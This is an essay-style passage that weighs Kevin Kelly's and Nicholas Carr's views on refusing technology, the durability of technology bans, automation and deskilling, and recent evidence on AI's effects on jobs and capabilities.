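Kelly nevertheless faults the Amish for using other people's inventions without inventing much in return. He told Beaty that an Amish girl has one destiny, motherhood, and that a boy can be a farmer or a mechanic. If everyone lived like that, nobody would add to the possibilities others choose from. He concludes that people should minimize the technology in their own lives while maximizing it in the world.

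A post in The New Atlantis accused Kelly of contradicting himself by telling an interviewer first that people don't really have the option of ignoring technology, and then that there would always be a way to opt out. The two statements are compatible if individuals can refuse a technology but whole societies cannot, which is roughly what Kelly believes. He wrote that he had seen no evidence of people outside such communities learning to give up technologies as a group.

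### Whether bans last

Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years, counting only official prohibitions by a nation, culture or religious group. He found about 40. Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139, but soldiers went on using it. The guild of French scribes kept printing out of Paris for only 20 years. A few bans lasted for centuries, such as China's on ships of exploration, but Kelly concluded in *The Futility of Prohibition* that all of them were "in effect postponements". The data are rough. Kelly says on his blog that Japan outlawed guns for one century, but in his book he says three.

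Kelly also plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, and found that bans were getting shorter. But he plotted only bans that had ended, which left out the most successful modern bans. This would make bans appear to get shorter even if their lengths had not changed. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and half last 100. By 2010, all the bans begun in 1800 would have ended, with an average length of 55 years. Of those begun in 1990, only the 10-year bans would have ended, so the average on the chart would be 10 years.

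In the book, Kelly allows one exception, nuclear weapons. The world's stock fell from 65,000 in 1986 to about 20,000, and he calls this the only worldwide relinquishment that seems to be working. Yet a few pages later he mentions the damage that the coolant Freon did to the ozone layer. As the Canadian website CIS (2025) points out, a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, banned most chemicals of that kind, every country ratified it, and the ozone layer has recovered significantly. Most countries also ban human cloning.

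Kelly adds that more and more countries are able to make nuclear weapons, but this helps his opponents, because most of those countries have not made any. The University of Michigan School of Information credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 with limiting an 80-year-old technology to eight or nine countries. Other restraints fall outside Kelly's definition because nobody issued a ban. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of American nuclear power, which people in the 1970s expected to be the power of the future. No American plant begun after 1978 went into service until 2023, while other technologies advanced. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) likewise finds that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many had thought inevitable.

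Kelly has replies to some of these cases. Manufacturers replaced Freon with other coolants, so refrigeration continued, and few people want to clone themselves. But the survey shows only that bans often fail when a technology is useful, easy to copy and legal somewhere else, conditions that fit most software much better than they fit nuclear weapons. It does not establish his claim that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped".

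Kelly would find a better use for a technology rather than ban it. His example is DDT, which did great damage when farmers sprayed it on cotton but saved many lives when people used it inside their homes against malaria. But to reserve DDT for that use, a government has to forbid farmers to spray it on their fields, so redirecting a technology can itself require a ban.

Kelly's better argument is that nobody knows in advance what a technology will do. Edison listed possible uses for his phonograph and added music almost as an afterthought. The first critics of cars worried about exploding engines, and traffic jams appeared only once there were many cars. Kelly therefore wants people to try new technologies early, keep testing them and correct the harm quickly. The Amish do much the same, but they can still give up what they have tried.

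### The price of declining

Carr doubts that most people can refuse technology. In a 2010 blog post, quoted at length in *Technology* (Guntzel, 2010), he objected to calling heavy internet use an addiction, because the word suggests a private failing. He argued that people are also under pressure from employers, relatives and social norms to stay connected. The deeper a technology is woven into everyday life, he wrote, "the less choice we have about whether and how we use that technology".

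The New Atlantis reprinted the passage, and Jacobs suggested a correction in the comments. Refusing becomes harder, he wrote, and people with hard choices are in a different position from people with none. Another reader replied that a professor could no longer work without email. Jacobs is right about the distinction, and it matters because a government or an employer can make refusing easier. A university could let its staff do some of their work on paper, for example. But the distinction also reveals a weakness in Kelly's measure. Kelly told Carr that old options almost never disappear completely, which is true if one counts them without asking how hard they are to choose. In 2010, a well-known author could manage without a smartphone far more easily than someone waiting for an employer to offer a shift.

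Carrying out the duty Kelly proposes, to enlarge the pool of technologies, can also make it harder for other people to refuse them. Kelly stresses that each person who adopts a technology creates possibilities for others, as earlier programmers did for today's web designers. Carr argues that each new user also makes life harder for those who decline. Both effects are real, but Kelly mainly considers the benefits.

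In 2008 Kelly had treated dependence on technology as worth accepting for its benefits. Carr's article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" argued that the web was weakening his own ability to read and think deeply. In "Will We Let Google Make Us Smarter?", Kelly doubted the evidence. Carr had cited a scholar who thought that Nietzsche's prose became terser after he started using a typewriter, and Kelly pointed out that Nietzsche was also ill. But even if Carr was right, and using Google lowered people's IQ by 20 points when they were offline and raised it by 40 when they were online, Kelly thought most would stay online all the time, and said that he would.

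In Kelly's invented figures, a person who starts at 100 scores 140 online and 80 offline, and so comes out ahead on average by spending more than a third of the time connected. Disconnecting also becomes harder. At first, this person would lose 40 points by disconnecting, falling from 140 to 100. Once the offline score has dropped to 80, they would lose 60. Kelly also puts both kinds of thinking on one scale, whereas Carr feared losing a kind of concentration that fast searching does not replace.

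### Resisting as a society or alone

In *Superbloom* (2025), a book about how communication technology divides people, Carr is pessimistic about collective resistance. In an excerpt, *Who can save us from social media?*, Carr (2025) notes that Europeans can opt out of targeted advertising and personalized feeds, but that few want to. He also expects little from breaking up the big companies, because he thinks technological progress has "an inertial force" that continues whatever the companies do. This view is much closer to Kelly's than Carr's earlier emphasis on the companies' motives was.

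The reformers Carr most admires want to slow social media down by law, an approach they call frictional design. A platform might delay each post by a few minutes, limit how often users can forward a message, or charge them to reach more than 1,000 people. When Twitter tested a warning about abusive language, users cancelled or revised about a third of the messages it flagged. Carr still thinks frictional design will fail to change how social media works, mainly because people used to convenience rarely agree to give it up. In The Hedgehog Review's *Taking Tech to Task*, the reviewer is disappointed not to find a remedy.

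Carr thinks it is too late because, as the historian Thomas Hughes found, large technological systems gain "momentum". The public can shape a system in its early years, but later too many people depend on it. Carr believes Americans could have regulated the internet in the 1990s, for instance by making companies legally responsible for what they transmit, but missed their chance. So he still disagrees with Kelly, who thinks the broad direction of technology was never open to choice. Carr told Kapur (2025), in *How Technologies Divide Us*, that what happens depends on the choices people make or allow others to make for them.

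If Hughes is right, Kelly's advice to try first and correct later is risky, since a system's worst effects may appear only once it is hard to change. But Carr overstates the effect of momentum. Drivers were used to travelling without seat belts, and smokers to smoking in restaurants, yet most of them accepted new rules. Kelly lists seat belts and tobacco among the things that governments have regulated reasonably, and here he is more hopeful about the law than Carr is.

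Carr suggests that it may not be too late for people to change themselves. On the book's last page, which Meskill (2025) quotes, he recommends taking up positions at society's margin, "first as individuals and then, perhaps, together". That is roughly how Kelly was living in 2010. Carr's advice also leaves each person alone to face the pressures from employers and relatives that he described that year. The Amish instead start as a group. According to Kelly, an Amish family won't move to a region without other Amish until enough families have agreed to go with them.

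## Whether robots should take human jobs

Workers rarely get to decide whether their employers automate their jobs. In his *Wired* essay *Better Than Human*, Kelly (2012) argued that they should welcome automation because machines will take over dull work and leave people with better jobs.

Kelly's main evidence is the history of farming. Two hundred years ago, he wrote, 70% of American workers lived on farms, and machines have since taken over all but 1% of those jobs. The displaced workers went into factories that made farm equipment and cars, and later generations became appliance repairers, food chemists and web designers. He expects machines to take over 70% of today's occupations before the end of this century, including warehouse work, fruit picking and much of medicine, and he expects new occupations to appear again.

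The history of farming is a good reason to doubt that automation must end in mass unemployment. But the move away from farm work took two centuries, so much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other work. Kelly predicts that automation will replace a similar share of work in less than half the time, so more people would have to change occupation mid-career.

### Four kinds of work and seven stages

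Kelly divides work into four categories. One is work that people can do but machines do better. People can weave cotton cloth by hand, but automated looms make it by the mile for a few cents, and customers buy handmade cloth only if they want its imperfections. Another is work that people can't do at all, such as making a computer chip or searching every web page for yesterday's price of eggs in Kathmandu. Kelly thinks automation helps most here, since nobody loses a job when a machine does work that nobody could do.

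Automation also creates work that nobody knew they wanted done, such as driving a cart on Mars or designing video games. The remaining category is work that only people can do, at least at first. Kelly's main example is deciding what people want to do. He argues that when machines made food and shelter cheap, more people could decide to be ballerinas, mathematicians or yoga teachers.

Kelly concedes that only machines can handle most of the new tasks that automation creates, so more tasks do not guarantee work for people. He also thinks that machines will eventually do the work of ballerinas and mathematicians. He expects people to keep the job of thinking up what to do next, because "many generations" will pass before a robot can do that. Robots will then take over those tasks too, and the cycle will repeat.

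Kelly describes seven stages of being replaced by a machine, which he says every worker will go through repeatedly, whatever the job or salary. A worker starts by insisting that no machine could do the job. Next the worker admits that a machine can do a lot of it, and then that it can do everything but needs help when it breaks down. At the fourth stage the machine handles the routine parts perfectly but needs training for new tasks. At the fifth the worker lets the machine have the "old boring job". At the sixth the worker has a new job that is more fun and pays more, and at the seventh is glad that no machine could possibly do it.

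Kelly does not explain how a worker gets from the fifth stage to the sixth. For instance, he expects robots to drive trucks on highways and a new occupation, "trip optimizer", to emerge for people who tune the traffic system to save time and energy. A 55-year-old truck driver may have neither the training nor the savings to become one. Kelly says that success will go to the people who are best at organizing work with robots, which implies that others will do less well.

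### Carr's endless ladder

Carr answered in 2014 with *The myth of the endless ladder*, published on Rough Type. He quoted Kelly's essay and an article by the economics reporter Annie Lowrey, who had called automation a "virtuous cycle" because it frees people for "higher-value tasks". Carr compared this belief to a ladder that always has another rung for workers, however high the machines climb. He thought the belief was half true, and dangerous as a stock answer to unemployment because it excuses people from asking whether something in the economy has changed.

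Carr began with the word "value", which can refer to an employer's profit or to a worker's skill and satisfaction. The two often conflict. An employer can gain from a machine that needs fewer workers, or one that less skilled workers can run for lower pay. He wrote that a new machine tends to make a job more interesting at first, but as engineers build more of the worker's skills into it, the craftsman becomes a machine operator. This loss of skill is called deskilling.

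Carr accepted that the later industrial revolution created many good jobs. Mechanized factories made goods cheaper, people bought more of them, and manufacturers hired managers, designers and bookkeepers as well as machine operators. The growing middle class then needed more teachers, nurses and architects. But Carr argued that this happened largely because the machines of the time could do little. Even a highly mechanized factory needed many people to run it, and no machine could do the bookkeeping. Computers can take over much more, so the same thing may not happen again.

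Carr also thought that deskilling had reached professional work, with professionals increasingly looking after computers as software took over analysis and judgement. In a passage from *The Glass Cage* quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that when automation takes over a job, "the worker, skillwise, has nowhere to go but down".

Carr's last objection was to the verbs Kelly used when he wrote that robots will "help us discover new jobs" and "let us focus on becoming more human". Carr replied, as he had about the web, that only people have volition, not technology. He argued that employers mostly install machines to make money, and that jobs have always been a by-product. In his view, saying that technology frees workers hides who decided to install it and who profits.

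That is a fair complaint about Kelly's language, but it doesn't count against his forecast. By Carr's own account, factory owners who cared only about profit created millions of good jobs without meaning to. Carr's argument about what machines can do is more important, because in it he identifies a condition that held in 1920 and may not hold now.

Kelly's picture of the future also raises the question of who profits. He imagines the owner of a small organic farm who spends the day choosing tomato varieties while a fleet of robots weeds and harvests. The owner benefits because the robots' output belongs to the farm, but a hired picker whom the robots replace gets nothing from them. A reader of Carr's post made a similar point about Marx, and Carr agreed that in Marx's view workers had to own the machines before the machines could free them. Kelly assumes that everyone will have access to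 a personal robot, but he does not say how people without much money will get one that can earn them a living.

Carr wrote that great new jobs might well arrive soon, but that nobody knows what will happen. He objected to people taking the arrival of those jobs for granted.

### Pilots and autopilots

Kelly used the autopilot as an example of a machine that people are slow to trust. He wrote that it can fly a Boeing 787 unaided, but "irrationally we place human pilots in the cockpit to babysit" it. Carr (2013) answered Kelly by name in *All Can Be Lost*, an essay for The Atlantic, but quoted a different remark, that "human pilots should not be flying planes in the long run".

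Carr's essay opens with two plane crashes from 2009. On a commuter flight to Buffalo, the autopilot disconnected when the plane was close to losing lift. The captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled and crashed, killing 50 people. A few months later, ice coated the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, its autopilot disconnected, and a pilot made the same mistake. All 228 people on board died.

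Carr wrote that a pilot holds the controls for about three minutes on a typical passenger flight. Flying skills fade without practice, and Carr opens *The Glass Cage* with a January 2013 alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. The book also cites the researcher Matthew Ebbatson, who found that pilots who had spent more time flying without automation were better at flying by hand, though good pilots may also choose to do it more.

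Both men can agree that watching an autopilot is a bad job for a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in a 1983 article that Carr relies on. People struggle to pay attention to an unchanging display for more than half an hour, and skills they don't use get worse, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Kelly would solve this by removing the pilot, while Carr would give the pilot more to do, for instance by having the software hand back control at irregular intervals. Carr argued that every machine eventually fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

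Which of them is right depends on whether pilots prevent more crashes than they cause. Suppose that planes flying on autopilot alone would crash once in every million flights, and that pilots would prevent 60% of those crashes but cause one of their own every two million flights. Planes with pilots would then crash 0.9 times per million flights, slightly less often than planes without them. If the pilots' skills faded and they prevented only 40% of those crashes, the rate would rise to 1.1, and planes would be safer without pilots.

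Carr's evidence about fading skills therefore supports Kelly's conclusion as well as his own, unless airlines give pilots enough practice. In the Air France crash, Carr notes, the plane would probably have righted itself if the pilot had let go of the controls. But the autopilot had already disengaged because its sensors failed, and a plane without pilots would have needed another way to handle that failure. Kelly gave no figures on this, so he did not show that keeping pilots was irrational. Sue Halpern, who reviewed *The Glass Cage* for The New York Review of Books, thought aviation was one of Carr's less convincing cases because automation has made flying safer overall, which Carr accepts.

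### Skill outside the cockpit

Carr's argument is broader than safety. He describes an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen, who had two groups solve a puzzle about ferrying coloured balls across a river. One group's software showed which moves the rules allowed, and the other group's gave no help. The group with help was faster at the start, but the group without it made fewer mistakes as the test went on. Eight months later, when both groups tried the puzzle again, the people who had worked without help finished almost twice as fast.

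Carr found a similar pattern in a study of three international accounting firms. Two used advanced software that suggested the risks an auditor should consider, and the third used simpler software that left accountants to identify the risks themselves. Accountants at the third firm understood the different kinds of risk better. The firms may also have hired or trained people differently, so this is weaker evidence than van Nimwegen's experiment. Both results matter when people have to check the software's work or manage without it, but they wouldn't trouble Kelly much if the software were always available and always right.

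Losing skilled work can also make people less happy. In the 1980s the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to a hundred workers from five businesses around Chicago. The pagers beeped seven times a day for a week, and each time the workers recorded what they were doing and how they felt. They felt happier and more fulfilled at work than in their free time, yet at work they wished they were doing something else. Carr concludes that people are bad judges of which tasks they would be better off without. This is a problem for Kelly's fifth stage, in which the worker gladly gives up the old job, because a worker can gladly give up a task and still miss it later.

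Carr does not want to stop automation. He writes in *The Glass Cage* that it has greatly improved people's circumstances and, if used wisely, can lead them to more fulfilling work. In an endorsement used to publicize the book, Kelly called Carr "our most informed, intelligent critic of technology" and said that "since we are going to automate everything", the book had convinced him that people should do it wisely. The praise seems sincere, but it assumes that everything will be automated and that people can choose only how. Carr wanted people to ask which tasks to hand over and which to keep, a choice he calls ethical.

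### What has happened to jobs

History supports Kelly's claim that new occupations replace old ones. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economist David Autor and colleagues traced new job titles in the US census since 1940 and estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 were doing kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. But they also found that the new work had changed. Until 1980, much of it was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so some workers have moved into lower-paid jobs.

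The newest research concerns generative AI, which writes text and computer code and so affects the professional work Carr worried about. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare jobs that AI can affect a great deal, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it affects less. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the others, after adjustment for changes that affected whole firms.

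In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with data up to June, the gap was 19%. Employers had 81 young workers in exposed jobs for every 100 they would have had if those jobs had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly assists workers.

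The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those surveys, the government's Current Population Survey, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for their first jobs. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

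These findings are compatible, because a graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a shop instead is not unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, gives some evidence that this is happening. Among new graduates with the greatest exposure to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Kelly predicts in his sixth stage that workers will get new jobs that pay more, but these graduates are starting their careers on lower pay. Some may catch up later.

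Workers' own reports are more encouraging. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% (roughly 38 people) said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6% (roughly 75) said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. But people can't report losing a job they were never offered, and the payroll records suggest that most of the losses among young workers happen this way.

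So far, Kelly is right that AI has not caused mass unemployment, and Carr is right that nobody can assume the people it affects will get better jobs. The reduction in hiring may also leave firms with too few experienced people later, because junior employees learn by doing the simpler tasks that some firms give to software. That would be deskilling across a generation, even if no individual worker lost a skill. Fairlie and Wu note that AI could also have the opposite effect if it lets people enter an occupation with less expertise.

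### What became of Baxter

Kelly's model for future robots was Baxter, a two-armed factory robot designed by Rodney Brooks. It cost $22,000, whereas Kelly put the lifetime cost of an ordinary industrial robot at $500,000, most of it for programming and maintenance. Workers could train Baxter by moving its arms through a task, and it could sense a collision, so it did not need a cage. Kelly compared it to the first personal computers and predicted that people would dismiss it as a toy because it lacked features such as sub-millimetre precision.

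Many factories turned out to need that precision. Baxter sold poorly, and Brooks's company, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018. Other manufacturers, notably Universal Robots in Denmark, did better with robots that work beside people. This fits Kelly's view that only general forms of technology are inevitable. Kelly also told workers that their pay would depend on how well they worked with robots, but his view was little help to anyone deciding in 2012 which robots to learn to work with.

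### Whether there will always be another task

Kelly's ladder depends on a supply of tasks that machines cannot yet do. If machines could do each new task as soon as people thought of it, a displaced worker would have nothing to move on to. His 2017 essay against the idea of superhuman AI explains why he expected the supply to last.

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argued that intelligence consists of many abilities, not a single quantity that machines can have more of than people. He said engineers have to trade these abilities off against one another, so no single machine will do everything better than people. He compared this to physical strength, where machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

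Even if that is right, it does not protect jobs. An employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper needs only a machine that keeps books, not one that can also drive. Kelly's comparison with physical work counts against him, because specialized machines took over most heavy labour even though no single machine was good at all of it. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to his essay, also found his case unconvincing and said machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass people's eventually.

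People could still find work even if machines did everything better, as long as machines were scarce enough that their owners preferred to use them for something else. But an employer would have little reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that might be less than the person could live on. People might also find work because some customers want a person to do it, as Kelly's remark about handmade cloth suggests. Those customers would still pay to watch a ballerina even if a robot danced better. It's hard to know how many people could earn a living that way.

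Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that AI was improving exponentially, however one measured it. He thought the money and computing power going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. That is no longer true. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

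The models are weaker where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to Kelly's expectation that people would keep the work of deciding what is worth doing. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks like these too.

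The speed of AI progress is a problem for Kelly's seven stages even if new tasks keep appearing, because people need time to learn them. If METR's trend continued, models at the end of a two-year course could complete software tasks about a hundred times as long as they could at the start. Many jobs involve more than such tasks, but someone choosing a course would struggle to predict which skills will still be in demand when they finish.

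People may well keep deciding what they want even if machines become better at predicting it, because the decision is theirs to make. They would then still have the task Kelly thought they would always have, but it would be a job only if somebody paid them to do it.
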